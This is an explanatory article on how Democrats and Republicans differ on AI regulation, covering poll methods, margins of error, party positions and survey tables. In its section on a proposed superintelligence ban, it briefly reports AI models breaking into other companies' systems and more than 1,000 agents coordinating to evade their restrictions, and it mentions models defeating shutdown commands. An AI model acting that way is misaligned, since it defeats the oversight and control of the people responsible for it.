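# How Democrats and Republicans differ on AI regulation, by policy area

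## How party differences on AI policy are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of rules governments make for companies that build AI systems and for the people and organizations that use them. In the United States, these rules can come from Congress, the president and federal agencies, or the states. They cover subjects such as chatbots that talk to children, software that screens job applicants, sales of advanced chips to China, and the electricity that data centers (the large computer sites on which AI runs) draw from the local grid. Democrats and Republicans disagree about how far government should go. The size of the disagreement varies considerably by subject, and it also depends on how a pollster words the question and whether the respondents are voters or politicians.

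Republicans have held the White House and both chambers of Congress since January 2025. They began with 220 seats in the House of Representatives to the Democrats' 215, as Heavey reported in *Donald Trump, Republicans clinch final election win*, so in principle three Republican defectors could sink a bill that every Democrat opposed. President Donald Trump's administration has favored light regulation, as laid out in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for mandatory rules, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. In 2025 and 2026, Congress mostly promoted AI development and passed little that restricted the technology, apart from narrow measures such as a 2025 law against posting intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent.

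That arrangement ends in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers after winning the November 2026 midterm elections. Franzen (2026) pointed out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they gain power over investigations and spending as well as legislation. But Trump stays in office and can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 therefore all date from a period of Republican government, and respondents who complained about "the government" were complaining about a Republican one.

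### Gaps and majorities

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a given answer to a question. A bipartisan majority means that more than half of each party gives that answer. "Bipartisan agreement" in a headline can mean either a small gap or a bipartisan majority, and a poll can find one without the other.

The parties can differ widely on a rule that most people in both support. If 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans want a rule, it has a bipartisan majority despite a 22-point gap. If 45% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans want a different rule, the gap is only 2 points, but the rule lacks a majority in either party. A legislator who needs support from voters in both parties has it for the first rule but not the second. How many people oppose a rule and how many are unsure also matters. A rule with 43% in favor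 might still win people over if 20% are against it and the rest are unsure, but probably won't if the other 57% are against it.

### What a question can establish

Pollsters ask about AI in several ways that are easy to confuse. A concern question asks whether AI is harmful or worrying and goes no further: "How worried are you about the effect of AI chatbots on children?" A government-role question asks whether, how or how much government should act: "Should the government require chatbot companies to protect children who use their products?" A trade-off question makes people choose between two goals: "Which matters more to you, keeping children off chatbots meant for adults, or letting adults use them without proving their age?" (These are made-up wordings, not questions from a real poll.)

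A parent who is very worried about chatbots may still think that protecting children is a job for families, or may doubt that officials would write sensible rules. Conversely, many people want food inspectors without worrying much about the safety of their food. And someone who wants government to protect children has not said what they would give up for it, which a legislature often has to settle when it writes the bill.

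Concern about AI and demand for regulation can differ widely, even among the same respondents. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey that asked 1,320 adults about both in June and July 2026. Forty-one percent of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, a gap of 5 points. But 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points. At least 39% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans therefore said government had done too little without expecting AI's overall impact to be negative. Estimating demand for regulation from the concern question would have produced figures that were too low for both parties and missed most of the gap between them.

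An answer of "too little" measures opinion relative to whatever rules exist at the time. A person who wants AI-made videos to carry a label and a person who wants a federal agency to license every large model will both choose it. Some Democrats may also have been judging Trump as much as AI policy, and the question does not separate the two.

Questions about trust are also hard to interpret. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In a separate survey in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Because a Democrat can distrust the administration in office and still want a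 strict law, the 36% figure doesn't show that Democrats are reluctant to regulate AI.

Questions about the government's role can also let respondents support a goal without considering what they would give up for it. In September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about half gave the same rating to promoting innovation, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Because respondents could rate both goals highly, these answers don't show which one they would prioritize if the two conflicted.

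A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two risks. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict regulation that might let a country such as China take the lead. More people in both parties said limited regulation was the bigger risk, but at 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats, they were not a majority in either. Nearly a quarter of all respondents were not sure. The gap between the Democrats' 42% and the 80% from Annenberg doesn't show a fall in support, because the two polls asked different people different questions. But the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who says there is "too little regulation" would keep that view if strict regulation might let China take the lead.

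### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

Surveys rely on respondents to report their own party, and many Americans don't name one at first. In Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026), based on more than 13,000 interviews during 2025, 27% of adults identified as Democrats, 27% as Republicans and 45% as independents. When asked which party they leaned toward, most independents chose one. Of all adults, 20% leaned Democratic, 15% leaned Republican and 10% leaned toward neither party. Many pollsters count "leaners", the independents who prefer a party, with that party. This raises the Democratic share to 47% and the Republican share to 42%, with leaners making up more than two-fifths of the Democratic group and more than a third of the Republican group.

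The usual defense of counting leaners as partisans is that they resemble open partisans in their views and behavior, as Pew Research Center's *Why We Include Leaners With Partisans* argues. This is mostly true, but Pew Research Center's *Political Independents* records exceptions, especially on the Republican side. In 2017, 40% of people who called themselves Republicans favored same-sex marriage, compared with 58% of Republican leaners. Leaners were then about a third of the combined group, so including them raises the "Republican" figure from 40% to roughly 46%. The two groups also differed on whether the economic system is fair to most Americans, with 63% of Republicans and 49% of leaners saying yes. They differed little on the size of government, with 74% of Republicans and 78% of leaners preferring a smaller one. AI regulation touches both the size of government and the power of large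 companies, so the choice of whom to count could easily move a party's figure by a few points.

### Samples and margins of error

In a probability sample, pollsters choose whom to invite at random. For AP-NORC's polls, NORC randomly selects households from a list that covers about 97% of households. It invites them by mail, phone and email and in person to join a standing panel, then draws respondents for each poll from that panel. Pew recruits its own panel by randomly selecting home addresses. Fox News picks names at random from a file of registered voters, according to the Fox News (2026) methodology statement, so its results describe registered voters rather than all adults.

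An opt-in sample consists of volunteers from web panels. The pollster weights their answers, counting some more heavily than others, so that the group resembles the population in age, education, party and other traits. The Harvard Harris Poll (2025) uses an opt-in sample, as does Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which surveyed 5,154 adults. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* explains that volunteers may differ from the public in ways that weighting does not fix. This matters for a survey about AI because people who regularly fill in online questionnaires may be more comfortable with technology than the general public, and a larger sample of them would not correct the difference.

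Probability samples also have this problem, though to a lesser degree. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for its July 2026 poll, which accounts for both people who never joined the panel and those who skipped the poll. NORC also has to weight its data. The advantage of random selection is that the pollster knows each household's probability of being selected and can calculate how much chance might have distorted the result.

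*How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske 2026) defines the margin of error as the range around a poll's figure within which the true figure probably lies. Pollsters normally set the range so that it would include the true figure in 95 polls out of 100. For a simple random sample and an answer near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people polled. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives examples of a 3-point margin for 1,067 people and an 8-point margin for 160. Weighting increases the margin by an amount statisticians call the design effect.

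The figure for one party rests on only part of the sample, so its margin is always wider than the headline one. In July 2026 AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,165 adults, with a margin of 3.7 points. For the 530 Democrats among them, leaners included, the margin was 5.4 points, and for the 379 Republicans it was 6.0. A larger poll narrows these ranges but keeps the pattern: when AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,596 adults in April, the overall margin was 2.6 points and the Republican margin was 4.3. (The gap between the parties has a wider margin than either party's own figure.)

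In the September 2026 survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The 22-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it is less certain that a majority of Republicans held this view. The poll had 2,140 respondents, fewer than the April one, so the margin of error for Republicans was probably at least 4.3 points, and their true share could be slightly under half.

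Many opt-in pollsters also publish a margin of error, but it deserves less trust. Harvard Harris reported a margin of 1.99 points for 2,413 registered voters, almost exactly what the simple formula gives for an unweighted random sample. AP-NORC interviewed more people in April but reported a larger margin because it accounted for the design effect.

These choices make it risky to compare one pollster's gap with another's. In late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points, whereas AP-NORC later found a gap of 22. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but YouGov also uses a volunteer panel and reported independents separately, while AP-NORC normally counts independents who lean toward a party with that party. It is unclear from the published figures how much each of these contributed to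 the difference. Comparing policy areas, such as child safety and national security, is much safer when the same people answered both questions in the same week.

### Voters, officeholders and platforms

Even a perfect survey of Republican voters would not measure the positions of the Republican officials who make federal law. Annenberg found that 58% of Republican voters said the government had done too little to regulate AI, in a year when a Republican president was turning down mandatory rules and a Republican Congress was passing hardly any. A claim about what Republicans want therefore has to specify whether it means voters or officials.

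Part of the explanation may be salience, the weight people give an issue against others when they vote. A voter can want stricter AI rules and still choose a candidate who opposes them, because they agree with the candidate on taxes or abortion. Many adults also lack confidence in both parties on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, as Labow reported, 39% said that neither party could do a good job of handling it, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

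Officeholders' positions are measured by their votes, the bills they sponsor, the letters they sign and the orders presidents issue. Percentages from this record don't mean the same thing as survey percentages. Party leaders decide which bills reach a vote, so a proposal that would split their own members may never get one, and the votes that do take place can make a party look more united than it is. A bill can be called bipartisan with just one Democratic and one Republican sponsor, so the label doesn't show how much support the bill has in either party. The record also includes governors and state legislators, who sometimes fight their own party's leaders in Washington over who gets to make the rules.

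A party platform is the statement of aims that delegates adopt at a national convention, normally every four years. It shows what party leaders were willing to endorse in a presidential campaign, but it doesn't bind members of Congress, and ordinary voters have no direct say in it. Both parties last adopted platforms in the summer of 2024, so the platforms are a poor guide to arguments about AI that began later.

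## What each party wants the government to do

Most Democrats in Congress want laws that require AI developers to test their products and take responsibility for the harm those products cause. President Trump and allies such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas want companies to police themselves under existing law, because they think new rules would slow a technology the country needs. Some Republicans also want binding rules, including Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, though their reasons differ from the Democrats'. A few Democrats would stop development of the most advanced AI.

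### The Democratic case for binding duties

The Democratic argument starts with people who are exposed to AI they didn't choose. A job applicant has no say in which program screens applications and usually can't find out why it rejected theirs. A parent can't tell whether a company tested its chatbot before selling it. Competition discourages testing, because a developer that delays a product for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal duty removes that disadvantage because it binds every developer, unlike a voluntary promise.

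Democrats have applied this reasoning to several kinds of harm. Senator Ed Markey's Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would ban discriminatory algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending, and require independent checks on them. The No Robot Bosses Act, which Senators Bob Casey and Brian Schatz introduced in 2023, would stop employers from leaving decisions such as hiring and firing entirely to software. On safety, President Joe Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. Congress never wrote that requirement into law, so Trump was able to revoke it on his first day back in office.

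Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models invites developers to give the government access before release, but they can legally decline. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, a Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models under the order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

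Democrats have largely rejected federal AI safeguards they considered weaker than existing state protections, according to Politico's *Poll*, a May 2026 article about Trump voters and AI. Many also preferred to wait and see whether they would win back power in November. Democrats who opposed a federal AI bill in 2026 may therefore have wanted a stricter bill or a later one.

### The proposal to ban superintelligence

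Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in September 2026, would permanently ban one class of AI and temporarily halt work on other advanced systems. It has not become law.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems. In one, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and coordinated to evade their restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. All three companies had earlier said they would stop or delay development if it outran their safeguards, but Sanders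 and Casar argue that none has taken meaningful steps to honor this. Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", and both sponsors want Congress to hold the companies to their commitments.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the U.S. government. The bill would ban any person or company from developing or deploying such a system.

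The proposal would pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as defeating a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence.

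The definition is the hardest part to defend. Leading models already match skilled people at many office tasks, so a court might find that the bill's phrase "a broad range" of tasks covers products that millions of people use. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize existing AI. It also reported that Casar had named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This would be easier to apply and might win more votes, but it would leave out much of what worries the sponsors, including systems that people designed without AI's help.

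Sanders had tried a different route in March 2026. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Developers need data centers, so the halt would give the industry a reason to want that law. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* relies on statements by AI executives who have said they would like to slow down. Two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, made that conditional on other countries slowing down too. The moratorium would begin in the United States whatever China did, so their statements support it less than they seem to.

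It is uncertain how many Democrats would vote for the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support unclear when Sanders announced it, and noted that he and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had both been campaigning against data centers. Sanders and the Democrats who prefer standards disagree less than the word "ban" suggests, because the pause would end once an agency had standards in place. They disagree about whether development may continue until then, and whether any safety test could justify building a superintelligence.

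### The Republican case for light regulation

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) sets out the Trump administration's approach. Its first part is about speeding up innovation, and the first item there is headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The plan's main reason, as quoted by the trade publication Construction Dive, is that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

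Much of this argument is about timing. Nobody knows yet which uses of AI will matter most or which harms will be common, so legislators who write detailed rules now have to guess. A bad guess does harm that is easy to overlook. Companies have to pay lawyers and auditors to comply, which large firms can afford more easily than start-ups, and some products never get built. Officials and companies that have adapted to a rule may also resist its repeal. Waiting has drawbacks too, but its defenders expect most early harms to be small enough to correct later.

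At the plan's launch, Trump said innovators should be "rewarded with a green light, not strangled with red tape" (Washington Examiner, *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*). In September 2026 he predicted that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and said "We can't stifle it" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). He also wrote in a post that towns that refuse data centers will end up "backwards and poor", while those that accept them can expect jobs and far lower taxes (quoted in Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*).

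Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said at a hearing in May 2025 that the United States had regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s while Europe chose heavier rules, and he credited the lighter rules with helping the American economy pull ahead. The comparison offers some support for his view, but it can't separate the effect of internet rules from that of other differences between the two economies, such as energy prices and access to investment. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that hinder a new product.

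According to News From The States, the White House also proposed in its action plan to ask businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back. It suggested ending some federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI laws, but would leave states free to pass prudent ones.

Where AI harms need a remedy, the administration prefers to use existing laws and agencies. A company that uses AI to cheat its customers still commits fraud, and an employer that uses it to discriminate can still break employment law. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework with 27 recommendations, which relies on existing agencies for oversight, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The framework also asks for some new law. Its seven areas include child protection and workforce development, according to the National Governors Association's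 *In Summary*, and it would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

Existing law, however, mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and it rarely requires developers to prove anything before release. Trump has chosen to fill this large gap with voluntary arrangements. He called off signing an earlier version of his June order because he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead over China, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported in *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. The version he signed states that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

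The incidents of that summer did not change Trump's mind. In mid-September, after several AI executives had asked for regulation, he called their warnings a "HOAX". Two weeks later he brought industry leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on safety. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump described it as "morally binding". David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who had signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it doesn't commit the administration to self-policing forever.

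Such an accord can be written in weeks and revised as the technology changes, which is hard to do with a statute. But a company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger rather than a fine. Trump has suggested that this is enough. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. That safeguard would last only while such a president was in office. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already attacked the 2025 plan as a giveaway to large technology companies at the expense of public safety.

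### The Republican case for protective rules

The conservatives Hawley, Blackburn and DeSantis also distrust the technology companies. They see AI more as the latest product of companies they believe have already harmed children through social media and silenced conservatives than as an industry to promote. They argue that a government that cares about families shouldn't trust those companies' promises again.

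Hawley has extended this argument to work. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he warned that AI threatened to enrich a small elite at the expense of working people. Later that month he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with the program, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Trump's June order rules out this kind of mandatory condition on deployment. The bill attracted only two cosponsors, one from each party, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

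Blackburn is closer to the White House. In March 2026 she circulated a draft bill called the Trump America AI Act, and the law firm Alston & Bird judged that it mostly reflected the administration's priorities. The firm found notable differences on copyright, AI developers' liability and Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn would repeal Section 230. Lawsuits appeal to conservatives who distrust both technology companies and federal regulators, because juries can punish companies without a new supervisory agency.

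In 2025 she also helped defeat Cruz's attempt to suspend state AI laws for ten years, arguing that Congress could not stop states from protecting "Tennessee creators and precious children" until it had passed a national law, such as the one she has drafted. DeSantis objects more broadly. He wrote in November 2025 that barring states from regulating AI would amount to a subsidy for large technology companies and leave states unable to protect children or control the effects of data centers on power and water.

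Republicans who tried to use that power in 2026 met resistance from their own party. DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida with safeguards on the industry, but it failed in a legislature where Republicans hold large majorities in both chambers. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced a safety bill with transparency requirements for AI companies. According to Politico, the Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed the bill. The bill did not become law. Fiefia called it "disappointing to see an unelected federal bureaucrat discourage states" from dealing with problems in their own communities.

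Both cases show that Republican control of a state is not enough to get AI rules passed, even when a prominent Republican backs them. Neither case proves that Trump's opposition was decisive, since bills fail for many reasons.

### Republican voters and Trump's AI policy

Many of Trump's voters want more government involvement in AI than he does. In Politico's May 2026 poll, only 13% of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles and let companies work out the details.

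Dean Ball, who was the lead author of the action plan before he left the White House, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. The poll supports him on that, but it is weaker evidence for strict laws. Broad principles that companies work out for themselves are roughly what the White House accord offers, and a voter who chose that answer could be content with Trump's policy. The combined figure of three in four therefore includes people who side with Hawley and people who side with Trump. (It also describes Trump voters, who overlap with Republicans but are not the same group.)

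The poll found a divide between Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement ("Make America Great Again") and those who don't. Given a choice between safe, well-regulated AI and developing it as fast as possible to beat China, 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters chose safety, while MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing each. About half of the non-MAGA group (51%) expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of MAGA voters. Only 43% of the non-MAGA group thought the administration had done enough to keep the country in the lead, compared with 55% of MAGA voters. Trump voters as a whole were evenly divided on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

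In a result less favorable to DeSantis, 59% of Trump voters said the federal government should regulate AI, while 24% said the states should. Republican voters who oppose Washington's AI policy don't seem to do so mainly because they believe in state authority.

Republicans' approval of Trump's record on AI is harder to establish because the best-documented polls report results only for the public as a whole. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found in September 2026 that 23% of Americans thought he had handled AI well and 57% poorly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a polling project aligned with the Democrats, found 33% approval and 52% disapproval in October. In a November Reuters-Ipsos poll of registered voters, 26% approved and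 56% disapproved.

*Trump and AI* (2026) gives mid-September results by party from an opt-in sample of 1,007 likely voters. It names neither a pollster nor a sponsor, so a group with a stake in the answer may have paid for the poll. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president and 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Among all respondents, 19% approved of his AI policy and 52% disapproved. These overall figures are fairly close to those of the named pollsters, which makes the Republican result plausible but doesn't confirm it.

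Even taken at face value, the gap between Republicans' approval of Trump's presidency (77%) and of his AI policy (40%) reflects uncertainty more than opposition. Only 18% disapproved of his AI policy, fewer than the 23% who disapproved of his presidency, and 42% were not sure. Many Republicans apparently had no settled view of the policy, so Trump or his Republican critics could still win them over. Their views of AI itself can also change quickly. Navigator Research found that the share of Republicans with a favorable view of AI rose from 47% in September to 54% in October, around the time of the White House summit, although a change of that size in one party's subsample could be partly due to chance.

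### Where the positions part

All three camps accept that AI can do harm and want the federal government to do something about it. They disagree on the following points.

| Point of dispute | Most Democrats in Congress | Trump and Cruz | Hawley, Blackburn and DeSantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | Required by law; Sanders and Casar would add a pause and a ban | Voluntary | Required by law for advanced models, in Hawley's bill |
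| Who enforces | Federal regulators, including a new agency for Sanders and Casar | Existing agencies and the companies themselves | Existing departments, the courts and the states |
| State AI laws | Keep them unless federal protections are as strong | Override those that are burdensome | DeSantis would keep them; Blackburn would accept a protective national law |
| The worse mistake | Releasing a harmful system | Losing growth and the lead over China | Letting technology companies harm families and workers |

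The last row explains much of the rest of the table. People who think delay is the worse mistake will want proof of harm before the government regulates, while those more worried about a harmful release will want evidence that a product is safe before it comes out. More evidence about AI's risks might narrow that disagreement, but it would not settle how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk.

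Alliances also vary by policy area. Hawley agrees with the Democrats on mandatory testing, while Blackburn shares the White House's aim of a single national law. DeSantis and many Democrats defend the states' right to regulate, but Florida and California would write very different laws.

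## Where the gaps are narrow and wide within the same surveys

Comparing policy areas within a single survey avoids distortions from differences between pollsters. In the 2026 surveys that allow this comparison, the parties differ most on the environment. The gaps on privacy, children's safety and jobs are closer to one another in size, and their order is less certain than the published percentages make it appear.

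### What people want the government to prioritize

The table covers six of the government goals AP-NORC asked about in September 2026. It shows roughly how many adults rated each goal extremely or very important and how the parties compared. The overall figures come from Ortutay and Sanders, and the party comparisons also draw on Labow.

| Goal | All adults | Party difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar shares |
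| Protecting workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar shares |
| Minimizing environmental harm | Most | Democrats higher |
| Growing the economy | Most | Republicans higher |
| Promoting innovation | About half | Similar shares |
| Competing with countries such as China | Slightly under half | Republicans higher |

When the gap between the parties is narrow, both may support a policy broadly or both may be split. About 8 in 10 adults rated human control highly, so if Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, a large majority of each party must have done so. Only about half of adults rated innovation highly, so similar answers there would mean that each party is roughly evenly split.

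Competing with other countries had the least support and also divided the parties. Fewer than half of all adults rated it highly, and Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats, so probably only a clear minority of Democrats did. Trump's main reason for not slowing AI down, that China would gain an advantage, therefore appeals more to Republican voters than to the Democrats he would need for a bipartisan law.

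### Where people expect harm

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 people taking part in both waves. Across the two waves, it asked what kind of impact AI would have on 13 areas over the next ten years. The questions measured concern about AI, not what respondents wanted the government to do. The table gives the percentage in each party who expected a somewhat or very negative impact.

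| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June–July 2026** | | | |
| Environment | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Education and skills | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| Privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| **February–March 2026** | | | |
| The economy | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Household utility costs | 45 | 31 | 14 |
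| Government services | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| Creative arts | 49 | 40 | 9 |
| Competition with China | 47 | 40 | 7 |
| Mental health | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Medical research | 17 | 13 | 4 |

Annenberg advises against ranking items from different waves together, because opinion may have changed between them. Within the summer wave, privacy and children's safety had the smallest partisan gaps and worried the most Republicans. The environment had the largest gap and worried fewer Republicans than any other issue except education.

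In every area, more Democrats than Republicans expected harm, by about 11 points on average. Democrats were evidently more pessimistic about AI in general during these months, which explains part of each gap. The environment gap is about 10 points wider than average, so something specific to that subject also divides the parties. The gaps on privacy and children's safety are slightly narrower than average.

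The result on China is hard to interpret. People could answer "negative" because they expect AI to make the rivalry more dangerous or because they expect the United States to fall behind. About 30% of each party were not sure, and hardly anyone expected a positive impact. Democrats were slightly more likely to expect harm in this area, whereas in AP-NORC's poll Republicans were more likely to want the government to prioritize competing, so worry about a subject is a poor guide to which party wants the government to prioritize it.

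The size of a gap also depends on which answers are counted. The table combines "somewhat negative" and "very negative" answers. If only "very negative" answers are counted, the gaps are 10 points on privacy, 11 on children's safety, 11 on jobs and 18 on the environment. Jobs then no longer divide the parties more than children's safety does, but the environment still stands out.

The size of the gaps also depends on how Annenberg sorted people into parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), an earlier release of the spring results, reports that 50% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected harm to the creative arts, a gap of 14 points. In the later release, the gap is 9 points. Both releases use the same interviews and report the same overall result (43% expecting harm), but the number of people in each party differs. The gap on government services shrank from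 15 points to 11 for the same reason. A difference of 4 or 5 points between two areas is therefore too small to support strong conclusions.

The widest partisan gap on AI in the spring survey, 65 points, was on whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. In the same survey, the gap on whether government had done too little to regulate AI was 24 points, with majorities of both parties saying it had. The 65-point gap was still the smallest among the eight issues on which Annenberg compared Harris and Trump. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

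### How uncertain a gap is

The margin of error for a gap combines the errors in both parties' figures. The calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true value by chance:

SE = √( d × [ pD(1 − pD)/nD + pR(1 − pR)/nR ] )

Here pD and pR are the fractions of Democrats and Republicans who gave the answer, nD and nR are the numbers of each interviewed, and d is the design effect of weighting.

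In the summer wave, Annenberg interviewed 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans and reported a design effect of 1.67. To find the margin for the 22-point gap on "too little" regulation (80% against 58%):

1. For Democrats, 0.80 × 0.20 / 643 = 0.000249.
2. For Republicans, 0.58 × 0.42 / 515 = 0.000473.
3. The sum is 0.000722, and multiplying it by 1.67 gives about 0.00121.
4. The square root is about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.
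5. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 7 points.

The true gap is therefore probably between 15 and 29 points. This range is approximate because the design effect of 1.67 is for the full sample, and each party's may be higher or lower. Rounding in the published percentages can also shift a gap by up to a point.

The 9-point gap on privacy has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be as small as 2 points or as large as 16. The gap on children's safety is just as uncertain. The gaps on jobs and the environment have similar margins but are too large for chance alone to explain well. On China, the 7-point gap is slightly smaller than its margin, so the parties might not differ at all.

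The environment very likely divides the parties more than privacy does. The environment gap is 12 points wider, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated. The real margin is probably smaller, because the same people answered both questions and those who worry about one harm often worry about another. The jobs gap is only 7 points wider than the privacy gap, a difference that could be due to chance.

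When a pollster publishes a margin of error for each party, readers can estimate the margin for the gap between the parties by squaring the two margins, adding them and taking the square root. For its September poll, AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the margin for the gap is about 6.4 points.

### A list of worries with almost no gaps

The parties look much closer in a June 2026 poll by Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm. The firm showed 1,033 registered voters a list of concerns about AI and let them choose as many as they liked.

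| Concern | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, scams or fake content | 61% | 58% |
| Privacy and personal data | 54% | 48% |
| Job losses or changes in making a living | 50% | 47% |
| Unsafe or unhealthy use by children and teenagers | 48% | 46% |
| Humans losing control of powerful AI | 44% | 50% |
| Bias, errors or unfair treatment | 35% | 34% |

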